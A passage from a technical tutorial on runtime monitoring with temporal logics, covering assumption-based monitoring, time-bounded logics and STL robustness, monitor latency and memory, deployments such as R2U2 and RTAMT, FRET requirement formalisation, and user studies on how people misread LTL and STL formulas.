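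Some properties are not monitorable in rLTL, although Ciccone and colleagues write that all properties become so. Mascle and colleagues give counterexamples, including the negation of "always eventually report", for which a monitor outputs ???? after every finite trace.

The overhead is small. On the 54 formulas that were already monitorable, the rLTL monitors were about 1.5 times as large on average. Generating one took around 2.6 seconds instead of 0.1, and part of the difference came from starting the Java program each time.

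### Assumptions about the system

The three-valued semantics covers every continuation of the trace, including physically impossible ones. Engineers usually know something about the system, and Tian uses this knowledge to rule out some continuations. The engineer supplies a model, and the monitor's verdict depends only on runs that the model allows and that agree with the trace so far.

One of Tian's examples is a bottling line with three positions. A machine adds a red ingredient at position 0 and a green one at position 1, and every bottle at position 2 must contain both. In the model, ingredients don't appear or disappear by themselves and the belt never stops for good. If a bottle leaves position 0 without the red ingredient, a monitor that uses the model reports a violation immediately, because the bottle will reach position 2 without it. A monitor without the model has to wait until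 the bottle gets there.

Assumptions about the system can also let a monitor reach verdicts it otherwise couldn't. Without them, a monitor can never report a violation of "the operator eventually confirms request 17", because the confirmation could still come later. If the monitor can assume that the interface deletes unanswered requests after 10 minutes and that nobody can confirm a deleted request, it can report a violation when the interface deletes request 17.

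Tian points out that using an ordinary monitor for the formula "assumption → property" can give a different result from monitoring the property under the assumption. After the faulty bottle leaves position 0, the system could in principle still break the assumption, which would make the implication true, so the ordinary monitor would remain inconclusive.

Monitoring under assumptions is in general as computationally complex as model checking, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes monitoring attractive. It also relies on the model being correct. Tian adds a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for traces that contradict the assumptions, but this verdict can come too late. If a worker tops up the bottle by hand at position 1, the monitor has already reported a violation that will not happen.

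A model is especially useful in a gate for a physical system, because the crash may already have happened by the time the monitor recognises a bad prefix. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), an untrusted controller proposes its next command together with a plan for the following ones. The gate uses a model to simulate the plan and runs the monitor on the predicted trace. If the plan reaches a state from which a trusted backup controller can keep the system safe, and produces no bad prefix on the way, the gate sends the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise, the gate carries out the plan it stored earlier and then hands over to the backup controller permanently.

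Abate and colleagues allow only safety properties. To ensure that a robot eventually reaches a goal, the gate would have to find a way there itself, which is the controller's job.

### When the log ends with an open request

Suppose a log ends with *request*. The right verdict on whether the request is eventually confirmed depends on why the log ended. If the software just starts a new file at midnight, the run continues and the verdict is still inconclusive. The monitor should carry its state over to the new file, because otherwise it would never match the request with a confirmation that arrives three seconds after midnight.

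If the robot has shut down for good, no answer can follow, so the request remains unconfirmed. The choice between "until" and "weak until" can then affect the verdict. Some finite-trace logics offer a similar choice between a "next" that is false at the last event and one that is true there. Tian objects that users can hardly decide between these two versions of "next", since a monitored trace is normally just the beginning of a longer run.

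It is clearer to record the shutdown as an event and state what must be true when it occurs:

always (shutdown → ¬(¬(confirm ∨ deny) since request))

This formula forbids a shutdown while a request is waiting for an answer. It uses only past operators inside "always", so the monitor can decide when the shutdown occurs. A log that stops without a *shutdown* event is incomplete, perhaps because the recorder crashed, and the verdict on its unanswered requests should remain inconclusive.

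If a request must be answered within 10 seconds and the log ends 4 seconds after the request without an answer, the monitor cannot tell whether the deadline would have been met. A report should list the request as open, separately from successes and violations. The log must also record when recording stopped. Otherwise, a log that ended 4 seconds after the request would look the same as one that continued for an hour without an answer.

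## Deadlines, durations and margins of violation

LTL can require an answer to every request, but not an answer within 10 seconds. Several later logics add time bounds by attaching an interval to each temporal operator. At a given moment, "eventually[0,10] p" requires p to be true at some point in the next 10 time units, and "always[0,10] p" requires it to be true throughout that period. The formula "once[0,10] p" requires p to have been true at some point in the last 10 units.

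Schirmer and colleagues write the takeoff rule for NASA's Swift aircraft, which must reach 600 ft within 40 s of the command, as

always (cmd = takeoff → eventually[0,40] (alt ≥ 600))

A threshold on altitude cannot replace this formula, because an altitude of 300 ft is normal 20 s after the command but a failure at 40 s if the aircraft has been no higher.

### Three logics with time bounds

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds intervals to LTL and keeps its true-or-false propositions. Its time can be continuous. In *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2023), for example, a proposition has a value at every instant, not just when the log has an entry. Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) is a simpler variant for systems that run for a limited time. It counts time in whole steps, and every interval has a finite end. Signal temporal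 logic (STL) puts numerical comparisons into the formula itself and applies them to signals, which are quantities that vary over time.

| Logic | Time | Basic parts of a formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL | Often continuous | True-or-false propositions | True or false |
| MLTL | Whole steps, finite intervals | True-or-false propositions | True or false |
| STL | Continuous or sampled | Comparisons such as alt ≥ 600 | True or false, or a number |

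The takeoff rule looks almost the same in MTL, MLTL and STL. In MTL and MLTL, a step outside the logic first converts the altitude to true or false, so the temporal part of the monitor can't distinguish 599 ft from 50 ft. An STL monitor receives the altitude itself.

Two readings of the confirmation rule need time bounds. The formula "always (request → eventually[0,10] (confirm ∨ deny))" requires a confirmation or denial at most 10 time units after each request, and "always (execute → once[0,10] confirm)" requires a confirmation at most 10 time units before each execution.

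It is harder to add an age limit to the single-use rule. The obvious way is to put the limit on "since":

always (execute → previous (¬(request ∨ revoke ∨ execute) since[0,10] confirm))

If the trace contains only events, this fails for the robot that drives off after 20 minutes with a jammed wheel. "Previous" makes the monitor evaluate the condition at the event before the execution, which is the confirmation itself. Its age at that moment is zero, so the execution passes. The monitor has to measure the age at the execution instead:

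always (execute → (once[0,10] confirm ∧ previous (¬(request ∨ revoke ∨ execute) since confirm)))

Time bounds can also express durations. If a robot must drive slowly for 30 seconds after a person enters the aisle, the formula is "always (enter → always[0,30] slow)". Combining the two operators allows short deviations. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, use this for a model of an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces on its tail that control its pitch:

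always (start (pc ≥ m) → always[0,T] eventually[0,t] (|pc − lep| ≤ n))

Here pc is the pilot's command and lep is the position of the left actuator, which moves one elevator. In the T seconds after a large command, no deviation of more than n from the commanded position may last longer than t. A plain limit on the deviation would raise an alarm at every large command, because the actuator needs time to move.

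### Calculating robustness

The robustness of a predicate is its margin, as with the predicates on embeddings. STL extends this to whole formulas:

- The robustness of x ≥ c is x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

The formula holds if the result is positive and fails if it is negative. If the result is exactly zero, the formula may or may not hold.

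Suppose two aircraft receive the takeoff command at time 0, and the monitor samples their altitude every 10 s:

| Time after command | Flight A | Margin | Flight B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 ft | −600 | 0 ft | −600 |
| 10 s | 180 ft | −420 | 200 ft | −400 |
| 20 s | 390 ft | −210 | 430 ft | −170 |
| 30 s | 540 ft | −60 | 590 ft | −10 |
| 40 s | 585 ft | **−15** | 620 ft | **+20** |

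"Eventually" takes the largest margin in each column, so flight A has a robustness of −15 and flight B has +20. Flight A missed the requirement by 15 ft, and flight B met it with 20 ft to spare.

The full formula also contains the command, which has no natural margin. One can give it a robustness ρ of +∞ when it is true and −∞ when it is false. The implication "p → q" means "¬p ∨ q", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(p) and ρ(q). When flight A receives the command, this is max(−∞, −15) = −15. At all other moments it is +∞, because there is no command to obey. The outer "always" takes the minimum over all moments, which is −15.

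### Early warning and the search for failures

Robustness gives the clearest warning for rules of the form "always p". Yamaguchi and colleagues show two responses of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. Their robustness values are +0.048 and −0.198, so the outputs peaked at 1.052 and 1.298. A true-or-false monitor would pass the first without showing how close it came to the limit. If the margin shrinks from flight to flight, an engineer can look for the cause before the first violation.

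For a rule with "eventually", a negative value early in the interval doesn't predict a violation. Flight B's robustness is −170 after 20 s, but the flight later meets the requirement. A monitor can instead calculate the range of final values that are still possible. If an aircraft reaches a new maximum altitude of 400 ft at 32 s, the final robustness can't fall below −200. If it can climb at most 20 ft/s, it can gain at most 160 ft in the remaining 8 s and reach 560 ft, so the final robustness can't exceed −40. The monitor can therefore report the violation 8 s before the deadline, provided the assumed limit on climb rate is correct.

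Engineers also use robustness to search for failures in simulation, a method called falsification. A search program runs the simulation, measures the robustness, and changes the inputs to try to lower it in the next run. With only a true-or-false verdict, every passing run gets the same result, so the program has no basis for choosing how to change the inputs. Schirmer and colleagues report that Toyota is investigating this method. In their example, a car's safety-distance margin shrinks as its cruise speed rises, so the search increases the speed until the car violates the safety-distance rule. A similar search can find the highest speed at which the rule still holds.

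Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the elevator model with both a systematic survey and a search. In the survey, they varied the amplitude and frequency of the pilot's commands over 16 simulations and mapped the robustness to find which commands brought the model closest to a violation. In the search, an optimisation program reduced the robustness over successive simulations until it found one that violated the requirement.

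Robustness values can also help compare designs. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros tested a cruise controller in the driving simulator CARLA. They defined robustness as the actual distance to the car in front minus a calculated safe distance. With one set of controller parameters, the car violated the requirement for over 15 s (more than 300 steps of 0.05 s) while it waited at a traffic light. With another set, it violated the requirement only slightly and recovered quickly.

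The long violation is odd, though, because the paper's formula gives a safe distance of about 2 cm for two stationary cars. Either the cars were almost touching, they were still creeping forward, or the distance reading was wrong, and the robustness value alone doesn't show which.

### Why the number can mislead

Robustness is easy to overinterpret because it combines margins that may not be comparable. Suppose the takeoff rule also required an airspeed of at least 60 knots, and flight B reached 68 knots. Its margins would be 20 ft and 8 knots. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller number, 8, so speed seems to be the weaker point. If the engineer writes the altitude in metres, its margin becomes 6.1 and altitude seems weaker, although the flight is the same. The sign doesn't change, but a search program would now try to lower the altitude margin instead of the speed margin.

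A common remedy is to divide the margins by deviations that the designer considers equally serious, for example 50 ft and 5 knots. Margins of 20 ft and 8 knots then become 0.4 and 1.6. This makes the comparison explicit, but someone has to justify the two deviations.

Equivalent predicates can also have different robustness values. The stopping-distance rule requires a robot moving at 2 m/s to stay 3 m from a person. If it is 2.5 m away, its margin is −0.5 m. If we write the rule instead as a speed limit that depends on distance, the limit at 2.5 m is about 1.79 m/s, and the margin is −0.21 m/s. Both versions have the same truth value in every situation, but they can produce different minimums within a larger formula.

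The way a program encodes a command also affects the robustness value. Suppose the program stores the takeoff command as 0 or 1 and the formula tests whether the number is at least 0.5. Flight A's robustness at the time of the command is then max(−0.5, −15) = −0.5. This value measures how much the command would have to change for the rule not to apply, rather than the aircraft's 15 ft shortfall, so it can make the violation look like a near miss.

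Yamaguchi and colleagues give a similar example in which a grant must follow a request within 5 time units. Each counts only if its signal reaches 3. In one run, the request signal exceeds this threshold by 1 and the grant signal stays 2 below it. The ordinary robustness is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to weaken the request. Their tool also supports an extension of STL that distinguishes inputs from outputs. This extension treats the request as fixed and returns −2, which measures the system's response. If the request signal instead stays 1 below the threshold, the ordinary value is +1 and the new one is +∞, which shows that the run passes vacuously because no request occurred.

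Because the formulas use minimums and maximums, a single extreme value can determine the result. If flight A's altimeter gives one false reading of 900 ft, the flight's robustness changes from −15 to +300. With "always" and a limit of 3 m, a robot that comes as close as 2.9 m to a person for a tenth of a second gets the same −0.1 as a robot that stays at 2.9 m all day. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention a version of STL with averaged operators that measure how often a condition holds within an interval. An average distinguishes the two robots, but it can hide a short, dangerous approach among hours of safe driving.

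A margin in feet is also a poor measure of delay. Suppose an aircraft waits on the runway, then climbs quickly, reaching 500 ft at the 40 s deadline and 600 ft at 43 s. Its robustness is −100, much worse than flight A's. Yet it was only 3 s late, whereas flight A may never have reached 600 ft. A separate measure, time robustness, is how far a signal would have to shift in time to change the verdict, and it is often more useful for a deadline.

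### How long the verdict takes

A formula's horizon is how far into the future events can affect whether it is true now. The horizon of an "and" or "or" formula is the larger of its two parts' horizons. The horizon of a formula that starts with a temporal operator is the end of the operator's interval plus the horizon of the formula inside it. The part of the takeoff rule after the outer "always" has a horizon of 40 s, and "always[0,7] eventually[0,5] p" has a horizon of 7 + 5 = 12 s.

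Raha and colleagues show why a shorter formula can be worse for monitoring. They look for formulas that separate the good drives from the bad ones in a small set of simulated drives, some of which end in a collision. "Eventually[0,3] brake" does so, and so does "¬clear → eventually[0,1] brake", where *clear* means that there is no obstacle within the unsafe distance. The first is shorter, but it has a longer future-reach, which is their term for the longest time a monitor may have to wait for a verdict. That time is 3 s for the first formula, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 60 m, and 1 s for the second, during which it travels 20 m. The first formula also requires the car to brake at least every 3 s, even on an empty road.

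The horizon is the longest possible wait, and a monitor can often decide sooner. One simple method always waits for the full horizon. It turns the formula into one about the past, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call pastification. The takeoff rule becomes

once[40,40] (cmd = takeoff) → once[0,40] (alt ≥ 600)

At every moment, the pastified monitor checks whether there was a takeoff command exactly 40 s ago and, if so, whether the aircraft has reached 600 ft since. Waiting 40 s doesn't delay the report of a missed deadline, because without further assumptions the violation isn't certain any earlier. But waiting can delay the report when something must hold for a set duration. Suppose a robot must drive slowly for 30 s after a person enters the aisle, and it speeds up after 2 s. The violation is certain then, but the monitor doesn't report it until the 30 s are over.

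*Temporal-Logic Based Runtime Observer Pairs for System Health Management of Real-Time Systems* (Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann, 2014) uses two observers to monitor an MLTL formula, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues. One immediately returns true, false or unknown, and the other replaces any unknown with a definite verdict within a bounded time. A flight computer can react to the immediate verdict, while the second observer completes the record.

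Verdicts can arrive late, so each one should include the time it refers to. Rozier (2017), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools*, illustrates this with a version of the takeoff rule in abstract time steps. The verdict for step 1 is "false" and becomes available at step 11. The verdicts for steps 2 to 12 are "true" and become available at step 12. This fits a command signal that stays on from step 1, a deadline of ten steps, and an aircraft that reaches 600 ft at step 12, one step too late. Anyone who looked only at the latest verdict would miss the failure. Rozier also notes that designers must choose whether to report verdicts in order or as soon as each is known.

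### How much the monitor has to store

A 40 s interval contains 401 samples at 10 samples per second and 40,001 at 1,000 per second, counting both ends. To calculate robustness, a naive monitor would search all of them for the maximum every time a new sample arrived.

A better method keeps only the samples that could still become the maximum. If the altitudes are 400, 420 and 410 ft, the monitor can discard the 400 as soon as the 420 arrives, because the 420 is higher and will stay in the interval longer. It has to keep the 410, which could become the maximum after the 420 leaves the interval. If the next altitude is 430, the monitor can discard all the others. Each sample is added and removed only once, so the average work per sample doesn't grow with the interval. The memory can still grow, because during a steady descent every sample might become the maximum later.

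Yamaguchi and colleagues use an algorithm of this type in RTAMT, a library that generates monitors from STL formulas. They varied the upper end of an interval from 100 to 1 million and found that the C++ version was roughly ten times as fast as the Python version. Even the slowest configuration took about 0.5 ms per sample. This is negligible at 10 samples per second, but it would use half the available time at 1,000 per second. They ran the tests on a powerful desktop computer, so a robot's onboard computer would probably take longer.

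A true-or-false monitor for a response deadline needs to store much less: only the time of the oldest open request, however long the deadline is and however many requests are open. Suppose the operator must answer within 10 s, requests arrive at 0, 4 and 8 s, and any answer settles all open requests. If an answer comes at 9 s, all three are on time and the monitor clears the stored time. If no answer comes by 10 s, the request from 0 s is the first to miss its deadline, so the monitor doesn't need the times of the later requests to detect the first violation.

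This method fails if each answer belongs to a particular request, or if the monitor has to list every late request and not just the first. In both cases, the monitor has to store a time for every open request. A minimum delay also breaks the method. Suppose an answer must come between 5 and 10 s after the request, so that the operator has time to look at the aisle. An answer at 9 s then satisfies a request made at 0 s but not one made at 7 s, so the second request stays open after the first is settled.

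For a recent confirmation, the latest time is enough, because a newer confirmation is always at least as good as an older one.

### What advances the monitor's clock

The 40 in the takeoff rule means 40 s only if the monitor takes one step per second. At ten steps per second, the same MLTL formula allows the aircraft only 4 s, and every healthy takeoff violates it. The bound would have to be 400 to allow 40 s. Rozier therefore wants time steps tied to real time, for example to the tick of the system clock.

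It is easy to forget to state the unit of a duration. One of Zapridou and colleagues' rules allows the cruise controller to brake harder than a certain limit if the car in front has done so for the last t units of time. They set t = 3 without giving a unit. Their simulation takes steps of 0.05 s, so t could mean three steps (0.15 s) or three seconds (60 steps).

The length of a step can also vary. Rozier notes that sensors on one system may have different sampling rates, and that many spacecraft subsystems take measurements more often as touchdown approaches. An interval of 100 samples could then cover 100 s at high altitude and only 10 s near the ground. Timestamps avoid this problem, but monitoring still requires an assumption about the values between samples. RTAMT's continuous-time monitors treat each value as constant until the next sample. If an aircraft peaks at 605 ft after 36 s and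 has sunk to 595 ft at 40 s, a monitor that samples every 10 s reports a violation, although the aircraft met the requirement.

Software often produces events at irregular times instead of regular samples, and it is tempting to count the events. A designer might write that a confirmation is recent if the robot's movement is at most the fifth event after it. The verdict then depends on how much the log records. Suppose the robot starts to drive 8 s after the confirmation:

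| Events in the log between confirmation and driving | Position of the driving event after the confirmation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Six battery readings | 7th | Too old |
| None, because a filter discards battery readings | 1st | Recent |
| Six steps such as "close gripper" and "lift pallet" | 7th | Too old |

The confirmation is 8 s old in every row. Discarding irrelevant events makes it look more recent, and splitting one action into several steps makes it look older. A software update that changes only the level of detail in the log can therefore change the verdict. Conversely, the robot with the jammed wheel produces no events for 20 minutes, so the confirmation still looks recent when the robot drives off.

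Counting events can make sense if those events make an approval outdated. If each trip changes the warehouse layout, an approval might reasonably expire after three trips. The rule should then specify which events count. Designers face the same choice when they limit how long an approval lasts for an AI agent, whose steps can take a fraction of a second or several minutes.

A limit in physical time can be checked wrongly when the timestamps come from different clocks. If the operator's console timestamps the confirmation and its clock is 3 s ahead of the robot's, a confirmation that is 12 s old appears to be 9 s old and passes a 10 s limit. It is safer to timestamp both events on one machine, with a clock that nobody can set back during the run.

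Simulated time can hide how long a monitor takes to run. In Zapridou and colleagues' setup, CARLA waits for the monitor before it takes the next step, so a slow monitor never delays a verdict in simulated time. On a real road, the car would keep moving during the calculation.

### Monitors on aircraft, robots and vehicles

R2U2 (Responsive, Realizable, and Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitor first designed for the Swift, an electric aircraft with a 13 ft wingspan. Schirmer and colleagues describe how it evaluates MLTL formulas and assesses the aircraft's health by passing the results to a Bayesian network, a model that estimates probabilities from related pieces of evidence. The requirements came from NASA and the US aviation authority and ranged from limits on single values to flight rules such as the one for takeoff.

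The Swift version runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. According to Schumann and colleagues, it only reads data, so it doesn't burden the flight computer or require the costly recertification that follows changes to flight software. They demonstrated it on real data from the aircraft. Rozier adds that operators often cannot insert monitoring code into an autopilot, because certification rules forbid it or the source code is secret.

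Two other NASA projects use R2U2. On the humanoid robot Robonaut2, it runs on an FPGA and monitors the sensor values that pass over the control bus, the shared connection between the robot's parts. For the Lunar Gateway, designed as a space station to orbit the Moon, it runs as software. Engineers translate the project's requirements into MLTL, compile the formulas into a configuration, and validate the configuration before they install it. Schirmer and colleagues describe how R2U2 fits into these systems, but not how many faults the monitors found.

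Cars have the same problem with closed components. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, a thesis about monitoring such components, notes that most existing methods rely on inserted code and so don't suit off-the-shelf parts. On an autonomous research vehicle, engineers instead derived atomic propositions from the messages on the vehicle's network. Their monitor, EgMon, checks MTL formulas with bounded future operators and can detect a violation before the full horizon has passed. It detected violations of several safety requirements in the vehicle's test logs.

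RTAMT's main robot experiment used a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a wheeled base and an arm. Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote one formula requiring the whole robot to keep its distance from obstacles, and one each for its perception, planning and control. They then disabled the path planner and supplied wrong waypoints, and the robot hit a desk. The planning formula failed first, followed by the formula for the whole robot, while the perception and control formulas held. This pointed to the planner as the cause.

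A plain threshold would also have caught that fault, because the planning formula only requires the path to stay a certain distance from obstacles. The time bounds helped with perception and control, whose formulas had the form "always[0,7] eventually[0,5] (error < 0.1)" and tolerated errors lasting less than 5 s. A threshold of 0.1 would have raised an alarm at every brief error, so here the time bounds prevented false alarms but didn't reveal additional faults.

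Detecting the violation at the traffic light in CARLA also required no temporal operator. The requirement compares the current distance with a limit calculated from current speeds, so a memoryless envelope would have caught the violation. Another CARLA rule limits how much faster the car in front may be than the test car, but it has no time bound. The test car violated this rule whenever the car in front drove off first at a stop sign or a green light. Zapridou and colleagues attribute these violations to ordinary driving, not to faults in the controller. Allowing the difference for a few seconds would probably have avoided most of these alarms and still caught a car that failed to follow.

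The takeoff rule is a clearer case for temporal logic, because every altitude on the way up is acceptable at some point in the climb. Two rules that Schirmer and colleagues suggest are also clearer cases. One requires the aircraft to start climbing within three seconds of a command to do so, and the other requires the lidar, a laser distance sensor, to produce a value every second. An aircraft that fails to climb can still be at a normal altitude, and a stopped lidar produces no reading to compare with a threshold.

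## From a hazard or written requirement to a checked property

A specification language is useful only after someone has decided what to specify. Engineers usually start from a hazard (a situation that could lead to harm) or from a requirement written in plain English. Every step from there to a running monitor can change which faults the monitor catches.

### Working back from a hazard

*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-rotor electric aircraft flying into strong wind. Its motors draw more current, and if this lasts too long, the battery may run out before the aircraft reaches its destination.

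A monitor that reports an empty battery does so too late to be useful, so the designer has to work back from the harm to an earlier condition that the aircraft can detect. This aircraft can measure motor current and estimate wind speed, so Perez and colleagues chose this requirement: if a motor's current and the wind speed both stay above their thresholds for 10 s, the current must return to its threshold or below within another 10 s.

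The designer then has to check that the warning comes early enough. This monitor reports a violation after 20 s of high current. Suppose the battery lasts 180 s from the start of the high current, and flying to an emergency landing site takes 120 s. Detection and landing then take 140 s, which leaves a margin of 40 s. If both periods in the requirement were 60 s, detection and landing would take 240 s, and the battery would run out on the way.

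It also helps to look for ways the same harm can occur without meeting the condition. A worn bearing can also make a motor draw too much current, but in calm air the monitor doesn't report it because the wind speed is below the threshold. In a storm, the monitor doesn't report the excess current if the wind estimate is too low.

Some hazards give no observable warning. For example, the warehouse robot might drive into a person its sensors have missed. For such a hazard, the monitor can only check a safeguard, in this case whether the operator approved the trip.

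### Properties at five levels

A designer who goes through hazards one at a time can leave a whole part of the system unmonitored. Schirmer and colleagues sort properties into five levels: item, system and aircraft, which they took from guidelines for developing civil aircraft, and mission and operation, which they added for aircraft that fly themselves. The last column applies their scheme to the warehouse robot.

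| Level | What it covers | Property of an aircraft | Similar property of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One sensor, actuator or program | An actuator reports its position within 2 s of a command | The gripper reports its position within 2 s of a command |
| System | Items that perform a function together | Acceleration over one second adds up to the change in velocity | Wheel rotation matches the distance travelled |
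| Aircraft | Several systems together | The aircraft has strayed at most 10 m from its path in the last 30 s | The robot stays within 20 cm of its route |
| Mission | The objective of this flight | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | The pallet arrives at the right loading bay |
| Operation | Rules for every mission | The aircraft begins a safe landing within 30 s of an emergency helicopter entering the airspace | The robot crosses the aisle only with the operator's confirmation |

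The levels are partly independent. Schirmer and colleagues describe a drone that fails and falls once every thousand hours. The aircraft is unsafe, but the operation may still be safe if the drone flies only over unpopulated areas. A monitor that checks the boundary of the permitted area then protects people, even though it can't prevent the failure. Conversely, every property up to the mission level can hold while the robot drives through the aisle without permission.

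### The fields of a FRET requirement

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers enter each requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. A FRETISH sentence has up to six fields and must include the component, the word "shall" and the response. The table shows the wind requirement and, for comparison, the rule that the operator must answer each request.

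| Field | What the engineer specifies | Wind requirement | Answer to a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the requirement applies | Left empty | While the warehouse is open |
| Condition | What triggers it | Current and wind speed above their thresholds for 10 s | A request is open |
| Component | What has to comply | The ROS component | The operator's interface |
| Shall | That this is an obligation | shall | shall |
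| Timing | When the response is due | Within 10 s | Within 10 s |
| Response | What must be true | Current at or below its threshold | Confirmed or denied |

Each field has an exact meaning, which may differ from what the engineer intended. A condition triggers the requirement when it becomes true, or if it is already true when the scope begins. If a second request arrives while the first is still open, the condition "a request is open" doesn't become true again, so the second request gets no deadline of its own.

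In FRETISH, the wind condition is

persisted(10, current_consumption > cc_t & wind_speed > ws_t)

where cc_t and ws_t are the thresholds. It is true when the expression holds now and held at each of the previous 10 time steps, which makes 11 samples.

FRET produces one formula with only future operators and another with only past operators. If P stands for the persisted condition, the past version amounts to

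always (once[10,10] (start P) → once[0,10] (current_consumption ≤ cc_t))

This has the same form as the pastified takeoff rule. FRET also shows the meaning of each requirement in text and diagrams and has a simulator, so engineers can check it before they generate any code.

Suppose the wind stays strong and the current drops below its threshold for one second in every 15. Each drop satisfies the requirement and restarts the 10-second count, so the monitor never reports a violation, although the battery drains almost as fast as it would under constant high current.

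### From the formula to a ROS 2 monitor

A second NASA tool, Ogma, reads the formula that FRET exports and writes a monitor in Copilot, a language for computing new streams (sequences of values over time) from existing ones. The Copilot compiler turns the monitor into C code that always finishes in predictable time. The C code only evaluates the rule, so other code has to deliver the latest readings, call the monitor and handle violations.

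In 2022, Perez and colleagues extended Ogma to generate that remaining code for ROS 2. Ogma now generates a separate program that subscribes to the channels carrying the current and the wind speed, evaluates its monitors whenever a new message arrives, and publishes a message for each violation. Another generated program logs the violations. The engineer supplies a file that links each variable in the requirement to a ROS 2 channel and a data type, and an error in that file makes a correct monitor read the wrong data.

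The work is a prototype with one worked example, so it shows that the tools fit together but not that the monitors find faults in practice. The generated program reports violations but doesn't block anything. Its violation messages are also empty, so an operator can't see which readings caused the violation.

FRET's "persisted" counts time steps, but the generated program evaluates every monitor each time any input arrives. If current and wind speed each arrive ten times a second, the monitor takes 20 steps per second, and "10 seconds" counted as 10 steps would last half a second. Perez and colleagues list evaluation on a fixed clock as future work.

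### What formalising exposes, and what it doesn't

Schirmer and colleagues point out that formalising a requirement draws attention to what is missing from it, and the FRET fields illustrate this. The requirement "The operator must confirm a requested action" leaves the timing field empty, so whoever fills in the form has to decide whether there is a deadline.

Schirmer and colleagues also compare a formal specification with handwritten code. Both are meant to check that the altitude increases over three readings within a second of a command to climb. The specification takes six lines and the code takes 41. The code has a fault that they don't mention. It stores whether the latest three readings were increasing, overwrites this value at every new reading, and checks it only when the second is over. An aircraft that climbs for three readings and then levels off before the second is over meets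 the requirement, but the code reports a violation. Few readers would notice this fault, which supports the argument for specification languages.

But the same paper contains two formulas that don't match their requirements. One is for the mission to fly to waypoint G by way of A and then B:

(¬B until A) ∧ (¬G until B)

This formula requires the aircraft to reach A and then B, and not to reach G too early. It doesn't require the aircraft to reach G, so an aircraft that turns back after B satisfies it. Adding "∧ eventually G" fixes this. The other requirement is that an emergency landing site is always within one kilometre, but its formula has a limit of 200 m. Both formulas are well formed, so a tool would generate a monitor from either without reporting an error.

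Templates may help people avoid such errors. *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns* describes how five Scania employees who had never used specification patterns each formalised six requirements with a pattern tool. They got 27 of the 30 right, at an average of 4.4 minutes per requirement, although the hardest one took them between 10 and 18 minutes. Templates can also lead people to add things to a requirement. One participant twice chose a response pattern for a requirement that should always hold, and invented a maximum response time because the pattern has a field for one.

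The sample was small, and participants could ask the researcher in the room for help. The paper concludes that engineers without training in formal methods have the most difficulty checking that the result expresses the behaviour they want.

### How well people write and read formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL. The study began with a research talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while explaining the logic and nobody in the audience corrected it. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which showed the researchers where people disagreed. In three later rounds, participants translated English into LTL and LTL into English, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

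A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic for finite traces and some of the attendees' colleagues. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The questions varied between groups, so small differences in these shares mean little.

| Participants | English to formula | Formula to English |
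|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| 24 symposium participants | 34% | 20% |

Writing a formula was harder than reading one in every group, and the author of a monitor has to write them. The most common error in the 2022 study was to leave out an "always". Without its outer "always", the single-use rule would restrict only the first event of the run, so any run that starts with a request would pass, whatever the robot does later. Some monitor generators evaluate the formula at every event, so the omission has no effect in them, but an engineer can't rely on that.

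Many students also read "until" as "weak until", which does not require the second condition ever to come true. Others wrote "(always red) until ¬red", probably to describe a light that is on at first and goes off later. By the usual definition of "until", this formula accepts exactly the runs in which the light is off at the start, which the students presumably wanted to exclude. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but a light that is off at the start satisfies it immediately.

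Judging traces was much easier than writing formulas. The symposium participants got 8% of the trace questions wrong, compared with 34% of the formula-writing questions. Judging traces was also much easier for every other group in the later study, including students who had just begun to learn LTL.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested something closer to approving a specification. They asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, about a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each question showed the starting positions and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether no plan could meet it or some plan that met it would lose. Each person answered 30 questions.

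The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

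It made no significant difference whether participants saw a formula, an English version or a decision tree, although most preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. The task also required reasoning about an unfamiliar game, so the low scores don't measure the difficulty of STL alone. Still, someone who approves a monitor has to reason in a similar way about a warehouse or an aircraft. In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, and concluded that the logic was still tricky to validate.

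Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its authors. Their results are compatible with the view that formalising exposes gaps, because an engineer can discover a missing deadline while filling in a form and still be unable to tell whether the finished formula is right.

### Translation by language models

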